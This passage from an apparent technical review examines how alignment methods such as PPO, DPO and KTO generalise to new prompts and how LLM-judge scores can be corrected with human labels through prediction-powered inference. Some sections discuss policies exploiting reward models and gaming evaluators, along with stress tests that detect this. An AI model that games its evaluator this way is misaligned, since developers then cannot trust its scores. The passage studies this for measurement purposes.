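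The result on sequential instructions is the best evidence in the paper that PPO transfers better, but it has other possible explanations. The reference answers came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model whose responses were also the training data for SFT. A policy that imitated that model perfectly would win only about half of its comparisons, whereas PPO could do better than the model. Kirk and colleagues also note that RLHF policies tend to write longer outputs. On a request with several steps, a longer answer may be more complete, or GPT-4 may have favoured it only for its length. Kirk and colleagues did not control for length. They also did not compare GPT-4's judgments with people's on the instruction-following task, and relied on the published validation of AlpacaEval's judge.

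Experiments on new prompts suggest that RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the distribution shift. This evidence comes from two new instruction sets, AlpacaEval and a sequential set, and it is unclear whether the sequential set is the larger shift. A later study measured how similar the prompts are to the training prompts and found that AlpacaEval is less similar than the sequential set, which is mainly harder. The results would fit equally well with the explanation that PPO copes better with harder instructions.

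### Checking GPT-4 on 25 articles

In one of two checks on GPT-4, their judge for summarisation, Kirk and colleagues had it label comparisons that humans had already labelled, released by Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 matched 71.7% of the human labels on Reddit posts and 65.5% on news articles. Annotators agree with each other at similar rates, about 70% and 66%. But other models had written these summaries, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4 judges SFT and PPO equally fairly.

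In their second check, which is more relevant, two people compared the SFT and PPO summaries of 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles with the reference summaries.

| Judge | Policy | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SFT | 40% | 8% | 32 |
| GPT-4 | PPO | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| People | SFT | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| People | PPO | 48% | 30% | 18 |

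PPO is 16 points ahead of SFT on news articles by GPT-4's ratings, but the two policies are level there by human ratings. The differential bias on news is 16 points in PPO's favour, which accounts for its whole lead. GPT-4's ratings also show PPO generalising better, while the human ratings show SFT doing so.

The sample is far too small to establish that reversal. GPT-4's 24% and 8% are six and two summaries out of 25, and the human comparison of the two policies on news has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The sample is also too small to show that GPT-4 is fair to both policies, though Kirk and colleagues conclude from it that GPT-4 agrees well with people both on individual summaries and in aggregate.

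The agreement rates for individual summaries, 69% to 74%, look high partly because most summaries lost to the reference. On news, people preferred the reference to the SFT summary in 70% of cases, so a judge that always chose the reference would have agreed with them 70% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 72% of the time. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.16, compared with about 0.42 for SFT summaries of Reddit posts.

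On Reddit posts, GPT-4 gave SFT the same win rate as human annotators did. On news, its win rate for SFT was 22 points lower than theirs. Checking GPT-4 on Reddit posts alone would have missed this error, although with 25 prompts the difference between the two datasets may be due to chance.

### What the generalisation gap measures

Win rates depend on the reference responses as well as the policy, and each test set has its own references. If the references for the new prompts are better, every policy's win rate falls, even if no policy has become worse.

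Although all the methods face the same references, changing those references can lower two policies' win rates by different amounts, because a win rate can't fall below zero. Suppose policy A is one point better than policy B on the Bradley–Terry scale, on both familiar and new prompts. The familiar references are exactly as good as B, and the new ones are two points better than B.

| | Familiar prompts | New prompts | Gap (points) |
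|---|---|---|---|
| A's win rate against the references | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| B's win rate against the references | 50% | 12% | 38 |
| A's win rate against B | 73% | 73% | 0 |

A appears to generalise worse than B by 8 points, although neither policy has changed. Comparing A and B directly avoids this problem because it uses no reference. However, if A's win rate against B rises on new prompts, A may have held up well or B may have got much worse. A judge that favours A's style would also still distort the result.

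*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides data to test how much this matters. It compares two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, trained with SFT and five preference methods. DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of responses. PPO and GRPO are online methods, which learn from responses the policy generates during training. GRPO is similar to PPO but compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

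One of their three shifts was again from Reddit posts to CNN/DailyMail. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each summary with the reference. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B after training only on Reddit data and for the untrained base model.

| Method | Reddit | News | Gap (points) | Gain over base model on news (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | – |
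| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 20.1 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | 42.1 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | 43.7 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 42.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the source domain and that GRPO prevents this. But DPO, PPO and GRPO scored within two points of each other on news. The gaps between their Reddit and news scores differ because of their Reddit scores, where DPO did far better than the other two. A developer who cared only about news summaries would have little reason to prefer any of the three, and one who cared about both domains should choose DPO, even though it has the largest gap of the four methods.

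PPO has the smallest gap because it did worse on Reddit than the SFT policy it started from. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to forgetting during unstable training. A negative gap can therefore be a sign of failed training instead of good generalisation. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, PPO improved on SFT on Reddit, so a result can depend heavily on how a method is implemented.

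The base model did 29 points worse on news than on Reddit, and over-specialisation can't explain this gap because the model had no alignment training on Reddit data. Compared with the base model, SFT improved more on news (20 points) than on Reddit (15), and DPO improved almost as much on news (42) as on Reddit (45).

Better references for the news articles can't fully explain the gap either, because the OLMo base model was evaluated with the same references and judge, and its gap was only 2.6 points. The gap must also reflect how each base model handles long articles or the task format. The comparison of methods also changed with OLMo. DPO trained only on Reddit data had a gap of about a point or less in either direction, while GRPO's gap was 8.3 points.

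### Learning from a teacher on the new prompts

Karouzos and colleagues also tried to adapt policies to the new domain without any human preferences for it. In pseudo-labelling, a larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote responses to the new prompts. The researchers marked each teacher response as preferred to the original reference, then trained the policy on these pairs. For SFT, they used only the teacher's responses.

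Pseudo-labelled SFT scored 83.4% on news with Llama-3.1-8B, the highest of any setting. SFT on Reddit data scored 36.1%, and SFT on the original news summaries scored 54.9%. The source of training data thus affected scores more than the choice of preference method did.

The policy had trained on news articles, so its good performance on news does not show transfer to unfamiliar prompts. Reddit posts were the new prompts for it, and it won 95.7% of comparisons on them, 12 points more than on news. The paper reports this as a positive generalisation gap because it always subtracts the news score from the Reddit score. Treating news as the familiar set, and so subtracting the Reddit score from the news score, gives a gap of −12 points. The most likely reason for the higher Reddit score is that the references there are easier to beat with this policy's style of writing.

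Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the teacher's quality or from the domain of the training prompts. They had the same teacher write summaries of Reddit posts and trained another set of policies on those summaries.

| SFT data | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news |
|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 72.4% | 44.2% |
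| Teacher's summaries of news articles | 95.7% | 83.4% |

They conclude that most of the benefit on news comes from training on the right domain, but the Reddit column doesn't fit that explanation. It predicts that the teacher's Reddit summaries would be the better training data for Reddit, but the teacher's news summaries were better by 23 points. The amount of data doesn't explain this, since a tenth of the news data gave almost the same results. The two sets of summaries may differ in some other way, such as length or structure, that the judge scores higher on any prompt.

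### Does the judge favour the teacher's style?

The result for pseudo-labelled SFT would mean less if GPT-5-nano simply favours the teacher's style. Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to compare 200 of the teacher's responses in the new domains with the original references. On news articles, it preferred the teacher's summary 96.5% of the time. They present this as evidence that the teacher's responses are a better training signal. It also means that the judge's preference nearly matches the one built into the training pairs. A policy that learns to write like the teacher will therefore win under this judge, whether that preference reflects quality or style.

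The paper has no human ratings of these summaries, so we can only infer that the judge overrates the style, but some evidence makes this plausible. Many summaries by the pseudo-labelled policies followed one template, opening with "The article discusses" and then saying what the author argues or recommends. Exact matching found this template in about 10% of their summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, compared with about 0.2% of human references and of summaries by policies trained on Reddit data. A measure of how much 16 summaries of the same article differ in meaning fell from 0.46 for SFT on Reddit data to 0.07. Karouzos and colleagues note that the judge can't detect this sameness because it is given one fluent summary at a time.

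Repetition is a drawback for someone who reads many summaries, but it doesn't make an individual summary worse, so it doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. GPT-5-nano and the Llama teacher also come from different companies, which makes the direct form of preference leakage less likely. They may still have similar preferences, which Li and colleagues could not rule out for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Having people compare the pseudo-labelled and Reddit-trained policies' summaries of the same articles would settle whether the judge was wrong.

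The study's human check covered a different task, a second shift from questions on the Reddit forum AskEngineers to questions on AskCulinary. It used 60 pairs of responses and three annotators for each forum. The judge agreed with individual annotators on 62–80% of the pairs that weren't ties, while annotators agreed with each other on 69% for engineering and 77% for cooking. Their average kappa was only 0.25 and 0.30, so the annotators are a weak standard here.

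The researchers drew the 60 pairs from many different training settings, so each setting has too few pairs to show whether the judge favours any one method. For summarisation, where the methods differed most, the researchers cite earlier checks of GPT-4, including one by Kirk and colleagues. Those checks tested a different judge and did not include policies trained on a teacher's responses.

One experiment shows how much the judge's instructions can matter. When the judge had a general instruction to pick the more helpful response, most methods had gaps near zero on the cooking questions. But policies trained on engineering answers often explained cooking in engineering terms. One described vegetables under a roast turkey as a way to stop fat from burning and causing flare-ups. Karouzos and colleagues then told the judge to consider whether a response suited a cooking forum and avoided technical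 jargon.

| Policy | Win rate, general instruction | Win rate, cooking instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering data | 60.1% | 57.1% |
| DPO on engineering data | 61.5% | 57.6% |
| Pseudo-labelled SFT | 76.0% | 77.6% |
| Pseudo-labelled DPO | 75.5% | 79.0% |

Pseudo-labelled DPO's lead over DPO on engineering data grew from 14 points to 21. Pseudo-labelled SFT and pseudo-labelled DPO also swapped ranks, though the margins were small. Neither version of the judge is necessarily right. A person who asks why vegetables go under a turkey may be happy with an engineer's answer. The judge was also checked against annotators only with the general instruction.

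### One shift does not stand for others

The third shift in the study was from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm. The safety score is the share of responses that an OpenAI moderation model did not flag as unsafe. The Llama base model scored 38% on cybercrime and 33% on violence, while the OLMo base model scored 36% on cybercrime and 48% on violence. Which of the two test sets is harder can therefore depend on the model.

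The effect of the alignment method also varied by shift. On cooking questions, the methods without pseudo-labels had similar scores. On violence prompts, OLMo scored 76% when trained directly with KTO and 58% with DPO. Pseudo-labelling raised most Llama policies above 95%, but for OLMo, adding DPO after pseudo-labelled SFT lowered the score from 96% to 63%. Helpful, safe answers and refusals can both get high safety scores, so the scores don't show whether the policies still answered harmless questions.

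Karouzos and colleagues tested each pair of domains in only one direction. Training details sometimes mattered as much as the method. SFT on news and then Reddit gave a 56% win rate on news, while the opposite order gave 35%. That 21-point difference is larger than most differences between preference methods on the same data.

### Separate scores for factuality, conciseness and safety

A single win rate can rise because a policy is more accurate, more concise or merely better at sounding helpful. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) scored these qualities separately in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They compared SFT, best-of-16, PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, again on LLaMA 7B. Llama-3.1-70B judged each response as better than, worse than or equal to a reference on each criterion, and ties counted as successes.

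Their human check was the largest in these studies, with 1,920 question-response pairs. Expert annotators agreed with the judge on 98.4% of verdicts for safety, 84.8% for proactivity (whether a refusal offers a safe alternative), 77.6% for factuality and 63.2% for conciseness. The overall figure of 81.0% is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the judge on a particular criterion. These rates are not corrected for chance, and safety verdicts may be easy to match if most responses are plainly safe or unsafe.

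The earlier preprint (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) lists the generalisation gaps. The table gives four of them for each method, in points, at the higher of two settings for randomness in generation. Summarising Reddit posts was the new task in this study, since only 0.7% of the training prompts asked for summaries.

| Method | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, sequential instructions | Conciseness, AlpacaEval | Conciseness, Reddit summaries |
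|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 | −1.8 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 13.0 | −7.3 | 17.1 | 38.6 |
| PPO | 18.8 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| DPO | 10.3 | −8.5 | 17.5 | −10.3 |
| KTO | 12.8 | −6.1 | 8.2 | −12.8 |
| ORPO | 15.5 | −3.4 | 17.8 | 8.6 |

No method has the smallest gap throughout. DPO has one of the largest losses of conciseness on AlpacaEval but gains conciseness on summaries. PPO has the largest factuality gap on both instruction sets, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that it held up best on sequential instructions. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different judges and training data, and Kirk and colleagues measured overall preference rather than factuality. Together, they suggest that PPO's advantage in overall win rate may not have come from greater accuracy.

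Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO have the most robust factuality, but the evidence is modest. With 1,033 familiar prompts and 805 from AlpacaEval, the gap between a method's scores on the two sets has a margin of error of up to about 4.6 points, which is larger than the difference between DPO and SFT. The factuality results for Reddit summaries are even harder to interpret, because a separate classifier scored the summaries while the judge scored responses to the familiar prompts, so the gap is between two different measures.

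Proactivity clearly illustrates the problem with references. For the familiar safety prompts, the references came from an existing dataset. For the two new safety sets, Llama-3.1-70B drafted them and people corrected them. Many of the references for one of these sets, DataAdvisor, were detailed and supportive. On that set, every method's gap was at least 19 points, and best-of-16's was 71. Part of that loss surely comes from the stronger references. The judge may also have favoured the references because the same model had drafted them.

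The safety results are more convincing. The false acceptance rate is the share of harmful requests that a policy answered when it should have refused.

| Method | Familiar requests | New requests, BeaverTails | New requests, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

KTO did slightly better than PPO on familiar requests but accepted 34% of DataAdvisor's harmful requests, compared with PPO's 2%. A developer who compared them only on familiar requests would have picked the one that was less safe on the new requests. Judge errors are unlikely to explain differences this large, since the judge agreed with experts on 98% of safety verdicts. Refusing everything does not explain them either, since the four methods' reported false refusal rates were about 5% or less. The study tested only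 one training recipe per method, so another version of KTO might have done better.

The same data don't support a comparison with SFT, which accepted 91% of the DataAdvisor requests. The SFT policy was trained only on ordinary instructions, while the other four methods also used safety examples. Its poor result probably reflects the lack of safety examples more than the method.

### New to the policy, familiar to the evaluator

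Kirk and colleagues also trained OPT models, another early family from Meta, on about half of the Reddit data and tested them on the rest. They split the data in three different ways: training on shorter posts and testing on longer ones, training on more negative posts and testing on more positive ones, or training on posts from a relationships forum and testing on posts from other forums.

They scored these policies with a reward model trained on the full set of comparisons, so the test prompts were out-of-distribution for the policies but not for the evaluator. This helps because the evaluator is probably more accurate on prompts like its training data. But the experiment can't show how well a proxy would rank the methods on prompts that are also unfamiliar to the proxy, which is the usual situation when a developer moves to a new domain.

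Between 49% and 56% of the evaluator's training comparisons were also used to train the reward models behind PPO and best-of-n, so shared errors may have favoured those two methods over SFT. For the largest models, best-of-n ranked first, followed by PPO and then SFT, on both familiar and new prompts. GPT-4 ranked the methods in the same order on news articles, so the shared data are not the only reason for this order, but they could still have inflated the differences between the methods.

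CNN/DailyMail has been public since 2016, so the pretraining data of the LLM judges, GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano, may include its articles and reference summaries. None of these studies tested whether that affected the judges' verdicts.

### What each study supports

| Study | New prompts | Who judged | Check against people | Supported | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | News articles, after training on Reddit posts | Human annotators | Not needed | Human feedback improved summaries on news as well as on Reddit | Which alignment method transfers best |
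| Kirk and colleagues | News articles; AlpacaEval; sequential instructions; held-out kinds of Reddit post | GPT-4; a reward model for the Reddit splits | 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles; none of their own for instructions | Under GPT-4, PPO and best-of-16 beat SFT on familiar and new prompts | That people would agree on news, or that PPO loses less than SFT in general |
| Karouzos and colleagues | News articles; cooking questions; requests about violence | GPT-5-nano; a moderation model for safety | 60 pairs for each question forum; none for news or safety | The training data affected scores on new prompts at least as much as the preference method did | That people prefer the pseudo-labelled summaries, or that online methods generalise better |
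| Janiak and colleagues | AlpacaEval; sequential instructions; Reddit summaries; two sets of harmful requests | Llama-3.1-70B; a classifier for the factuality of summaries | 1,920 items across the criteria | DPO and PPO refused new harmful requests far more reliably than KTO and ORPO did | A ranking on factuality or conciseness that holds across shifts |

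## Correcting proxy scores with a small set of human labels

Researchers who collect human labels alongside a proxy's scores mostly use the labels to check the proxy, then report its scores unchanged. They could instead use the labels to estimate the proxy's average error on each method and subtract that error from the method's average score. This removes the bias on average, even when the proxy is poor, but it usually saves fewer labels than one might hope because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error.

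### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method from 2023 that combines a small set of reliable labels with a large set of machine predictions. To estimate a policy's win rate, people judge its responses to n prompts. The proxy judges the same responses, and also the responses to N other prompts. The estimate is

corrected win rate = proxy win rate on the N prompts + (human win rate − proxy win rate on the n prompts).

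The term in brackets estimates the average difference between the proxy's judgments and people's. If both sets of prompts are random samples from the same source, the proxy's bias cancels and the corrected estimate equals the human win rate in expectation.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) give the variance of this estimate in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*:

Var(proxy) / N + Var(human − proxy) / n.

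The corrected score has two sources of sampling error. The first is the average of the proxy's verdicts, and its error is small when the proxy scores many prompts. The second is the correction estimated from human labels. Its error depends on the number of labels and on how closely the proxy's verdicts follow them, so thousands of extra proxy verdicts can't reduce it.

### A worked example

Suppose a proxy gives a policy a 62% win rate on 5,000 prompts. On 300 other prompts, human annotators give the policy 55% and the proxy gives it 63%. The proxy overrates the policy by 8 points on these 300 prompts, so the corrected estimate for the 5,000 is 62 − 8, or 54%.

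Suppose also that people and the proxy agree on 75% of the 300 items. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the difference between the two verdicts is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they disagree. Its average square is 0.25 and its mean is −0.08, so its variance is 0.25 − 0.08², or 0.2436. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 5,000 + 0.2436 / 300) = √(0.00005 + 0.00081) ≈ 0.029,

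or 2.9 points. The 300 human labels alone have a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 300), which is also 2.9 points. The 5,000 proxy verdicts have therefore added nothing. With these win rates, the proxy would have to agree with people on more than about 76% of items before plain PPI beat the labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fix this problem in *PPI++* by giving the proxy a weight, λ. For a win rate, *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) writes the weighted estimate as

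λ × (proxy average on the N prompts) + average of (human − λ × proxy) on the n prompts.

A weight of 0 ignores the proxy, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, so the researcher can choose the one with the lowest variance:

λ = Cov(human, proxy) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(proxy)).

In the example, the two win rates and the 75% agreement imply that people and the proxy both count a win on 46.5% of items. The covariance is 0.465 − 0.55 × 0.63, or 0.1185, and the proxy's variance is 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.2331. The best weight is 0.1185 / (1.06 × 0.2331), or about 0.48. The estimate becomes 0.48 × 54% + 0.52 × 55%, or 54.5%, with variance

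0.2475 / 300 − 0.1185² / (0.2331 × (300 + 300² / 5,000)) ≈ 0.000825 − 0.000189 = 0.000636.

The standard error is the square root of this, 2.5 points. Without a proxy, people would have to label about 390 items (0.2475 / 0.000636) to get the same precision.

| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 62% | 0.7 | None, because it is biased |
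| Human labels alone | 55% | 2.9 | 300 |
| Plain PPI | 54% | 2.9 | 290 |
| PPI with the best weight | 54.5% | 2.5 | 390 |

A researcher who relied on the proxy alone would conclude with great confidence that the policy beats the reference. But the 95% interval for the best estimate runs from 49.6% to 59.5%, so it is still unclear whether the policy is better. Adding unlimited proxy verdicts would raise the equivalent number of human labels only from 390 to about 397.

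Angelopoulos and colleagues find that the tuned version is essentially never worse than plain PPI or the labels alone. They estimate the weight from the data, and their guarantees apply to large samples, so the method is less dependable with a few dozen labels.

### Where the labels have to come from

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution. To measure how a policy performs on new prompts, researchers therefore need human labels for a random sample of its responses to those prompts. Labels from an earlier study on familiar prompts may give the wrong correction.

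In the earlier example, the proxy scored method A at 58% and method B at 52% on new prompts, although people preferred B. A correction learned on familiar prompts would lower A's score by only 2 points, to 56%, so A would still rank first. A correction learned on the new prompts would lower A's score by about 8 points and, on average, put B first.

Each method also needs its own correction. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can vary widely between models even if its error rates are the same on every model. In the worked example, the proxy correctly labels about 85% of the policy's wins and 63% of its losses. Suppose these rates also hold for a better policy with a true win rate of 70%. The proxy would miss 15% of that policy's wins and count 37% of its losses as wins. Because the policy wins more often than it loses, these errors nearly cancel, and the bias is almost zero.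 Subtracting the first policy's 8-point bias would give an estimate of 62%, well below the true win rate.

Correcting the scores of two methods, A and B, separately makes the comparison less precise. If each has 300 labels and a standard error of 2.5 points, and their errors are independent, the difference has a margin of error of about 7 points. It is often more efficient to have people compare A's and B's responses directly on a random sample of prompts, then use PPI to correct A's win rate over B. This requires one set of labels instead of two, but the labels are valid only for this pair of policies.

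Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid new labels altogether in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*. Their method, ANCHOR, ranks a newly released model from LLM judges' comparisons alone, after learning from earlier models how each judge differs from people. It assumes that

judge's log-odds = c × human score difference + bias from features of the two responses,

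where c measures how sensitive the judge is to the difference in human scores, and the features include length and formatting. Suppose a judge gives the new model a 70% win rate over an older one, which is a log-odds of 0.85. If the new model's longer answers account for 0.4 of this and c is 1.2, the human score difference is (0.85 − 0.4) / 1.2, or about 0.37. The predicted human win rate is then 59%.

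On Chatbot Arena data, ANCHOR estimated new models' scores more accurately than the competing methods. But it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and biases stay the same for the new model, and that the new responses have features that also occurred in the old comparisons. It also leaves out any model-specific effect that the features do not capture. These assumptions are strong for a policy that has just learned to exploit a reward model, because the exploit may be a feature that nobody recorded. Zhou and colleagues also show that more judge comparisons cannot remove the uncertainty from the limited number of historical human comparisons.

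The proxy must also not have been trained on the labels used to correct it. If a developer fine-tunes a reward model on the 300 labelled items, its errors on them will probably be smaller than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. The labels must also represent the standard the researcher cares about, because PPI corrects the proxy towards the annotators' judgements, including any mistakes they share.

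### How many labels a proxy can save

The number of human labels saved depends on the correlation ρ between the human labels and the proxy's verdicts. With unlimited proxy verdicts, n human labels give at most the precision of n / (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the labels and verdicts are both binary and the labelled items are a random sample, no other unbiased method can do better unless it models how the scores depend on the prompt.

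If people and the proxy each prefer a policy's response in half of its comparisons, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. The table shows what this implies for 300 labels.

| Agreement between people and proxy | Most that 300 labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 65% | 330 |
| 75% | 400 |
| 85% | 590 |
| 95% | 1,580 |

Most of the agreement rates in the studies of summaries and chat responses discussed earlier are between 60% and 80%, where the saving in human labels is small. Disagreement among annotators limits the saving further. If annotators agree with each other on 73% of pairs, even a perfect proxy would match human labels on only an estimated 84%, as discussed earlier. At that rate, 300 labels combined with proxy scores would be worth about 560 labels alone.

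Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most double the value of the labels. This holds when the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are, because ρ² is then at most one half.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts on those answers are right 85% of the time. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer, it also rejects correct answers amounting to 15% of the total, so only 10 of every 25 rejected answers are wrong. Here ρ² is one third, and the human labels are as informative as 1.5 times as many labels used without the judge.

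The worked example does not meet this theorem's condition, since the proxy is right on 75% of items and the policy wins on only 55%. The saving in the example is small because the correlation is weak. Win rates in head-to-head comparisons between alignment methods are often near 50%, so the factor-of-two limit will seldom apply and the agreement rate will matter more. The theorem is more relevant to tests of accuracy or safety, where a strong policy may succeed on 90% of prompts.

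Uncorrected verdicts from a judge weaker than the models it scores can also reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and models A and B also answer those questions correctly. A is right on 85% of the full set and B on 90%. The judge agrees with A on the 80% that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong, so it scores A at 95%. It scores B at 90%, because it marks B wrong on the 10% of questions that B gets right and the judge gets wrong.

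The effect still occurs to some extent with real models, even though they are sometimes wrong where the judge is right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B answers 79% of questions correctly. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers in place of the correct ones, the ranking of the top ten models changed considerably.

They then measured the largest possible saving in human labels on MMLU and MT-Bench. The saving was below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. On MMLU, it was often far below two. They report that earlier studies of PPI for evaluating models rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50% and never doubled it. An essentially equivalent method from 2018, which corrected BLEU, ROUGE and similar metrics, saved only about 10%.

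These experiments used models from 2024, and current judges are more accurate. But the policies being evaluated have also improved, and the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the policy. A large judge could save far more human labels when it evaluates a small policy, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

Using the proxy's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict also helps. When Dorner and colleagues scored each answer by the probability that Llama-3.1-405B assigned to it, the saving in human labels increased for every model, though it stayed below a factor of two for Claude 3.5. The probability implied by a reward model's score gap can be used the same way. It need not be well calibrated, because PPI uses the human labels to correct its average error.

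### Looking for errors instead of averaging them

A corrected win rate does not show which responses the proxy misjudges. If the proxy makes serious errors on only 1% of responses, a random sample of 300 contains about three such errors, too few to reveal a pattern. A researcher who wants to understand or repair the proxy therefore needs a way to find likely errors for people to inspect. The energy score tested by LeVine and colleagues was a weak detector of unfamiliar pairs, so it is a poor choice for this.

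*Evaluator Stress Tests*, published in the Findings of the ACL in 2026, proposes a different kind of detector. A stress test changes something that should not affect quality, such as formatting, and checks whether the score changes. On 1,200 annotated language-model instances, the detector had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. About a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms, and it missed about a fifth of the real ones.

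The detector's precision would be lower in a set with fewer real cases of a policy gaming the evaluator. If half of the annotated instances were real cases, the reported figures would imply that the detector also flags about 27% of sound responses. In a new set where only 10% of responses are real cases, it would then flag about 32% of all responses, and only a quarter of those flags would be correct. The detector is therefore useful for deciding which responses people should read, but the share it flags is not an estimate of how often the evaluator is wrong.

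Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for conflicts between the reward model and the policy in *Targeting Misalignment*. They reason that a reward model is more likely to cause harm where it strongly favours responses that a capable base policy considers unlikely, or the reverse. For each prompt, the base policy writes several responses. The conflict score of a response is

|standardised reward − standardised log-probability|,

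where standardising means subtracting the average for that prompt's responses and dividing by their standard deviation. If a response's reward is 2 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1 below, its conflict score is 3.

A second measure compares how the reward model and the policy rank all the responses to a prompt. It takes the number of pairs they order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so if the two agree on 10 and disagree on 18, the result is −0.29. The method, SHF-CAS, selects prompts with low agreement and high average conflict for labelling, retrains the reward model on the labels, and then trains the policy again with PPO.

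They tested it with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. In the safety task, the policy and reward model had trained on mostly different categories of harm. The table compares conflict-based selection with random selection of the same number of items, at the highest conflict threshold for each task. The scores come from a gold reward model, and lower scores are better for safety.

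| Training | Safety score (lower is better) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the original reward model | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random selection | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Conflict-based selection | −2.90 | 3.36 |

No people took part in labelling. In these runs, the gold reward models both supplied the labels and scored the policies trained on them. Results were similar when GPT-4o supplied the labels, so this overlap is less likely to explain the whole advantage.

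Liu and colleagues also cite the better policies they got from fewer labels at higher conflict thresholds as evidence for their method. However, random selection also did better at the highest threshold than at the lowest, also with fewer labels, so something other than choosing high-conflict items must have contributed to the trend. The comparison between their method and random selection at the same threshold is stronger evidence.

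Conflict-based selection misses errors that the policy and the reward model share. If both score confident false statements highly, there is no conflict and nobody inspects them. The log-probability of a response tends to fall as it gets longer, so a long response with a high reward can have a high conflict score just because of its length. This may help a researcher find length bias, but it also flags some responses that contain no error.

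### Why conflict-based labels need reweighting

Choosing prompts for human labeling because the proxy is probably wrong on them leads to an overestimate of the proxy's average error. Suppose the proxy gives a policy a 62% win rate on 5,000 prompts, overrating it by 20 points on 1,000 high-conflict prompts and by 5 points on the other 4,000. Labeling only high-conflict prompts would give an estimated bias of 20 points. The average bias across all the prompts is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 points, so the correct win rate is 54%.

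If the researcher labels 240 high-conflict prompts and 60 others, the average bias among the labelled items is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points. Subtracting that bias would give the policy a win rate of 45%, so it would seem to lose to the reference.

The researcher can correct for this by dividing each labelled item's error by the probability of having chosen that item. Here, each high-conflict prompt had a 24% chance of selection and counts for about 4.2 prompts, while each of the others had a 1.5% chance and counts for about 67. The weighted average is

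(240 × 20 / 0.24 + 60 × 5 / 0.015) / 5,000 = 8 points.

The weighted average is correct but imprecise, because 60 labels represent 4,000 prompts. If human and proxy verdicts differ by about as much as in the first worked example, the standard error of the correction is about 5 points, compared with 2.8 for 300 labels chosen at random. If the researcher labels only high-conflict prompts, no weighting can recover the average error on the other prompts, because they had no chance of being selected.

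Labeling some groups more heavily than others can also improve precision when the extra labels go to the groups where the difference between human and proxy verdicts is hardest to predict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge's accuracy is uneven across the evaluation set. Its estimate incorporates the judge's true and false positive rates, and one version lets these rates vary between kinds of output.

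Leaderboards face the same problem because they choose which models to compare. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPI to this case. A platform may compare close rivals more often to separate them, or show its best models more often to please users. If preferences do not exactly follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting it without weights can give a ranking that depends on which pairs the platform favoured, even with unlimited data.

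Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, divides the contribution of each human comparison by the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models. It also gives the LLM judge a separate weight for each pair, so that the judge has little influence where its predictions are poor. They prove that a more accurate judge reduces the random sampling needed, but that some must continue as long as the judge is imperfect.

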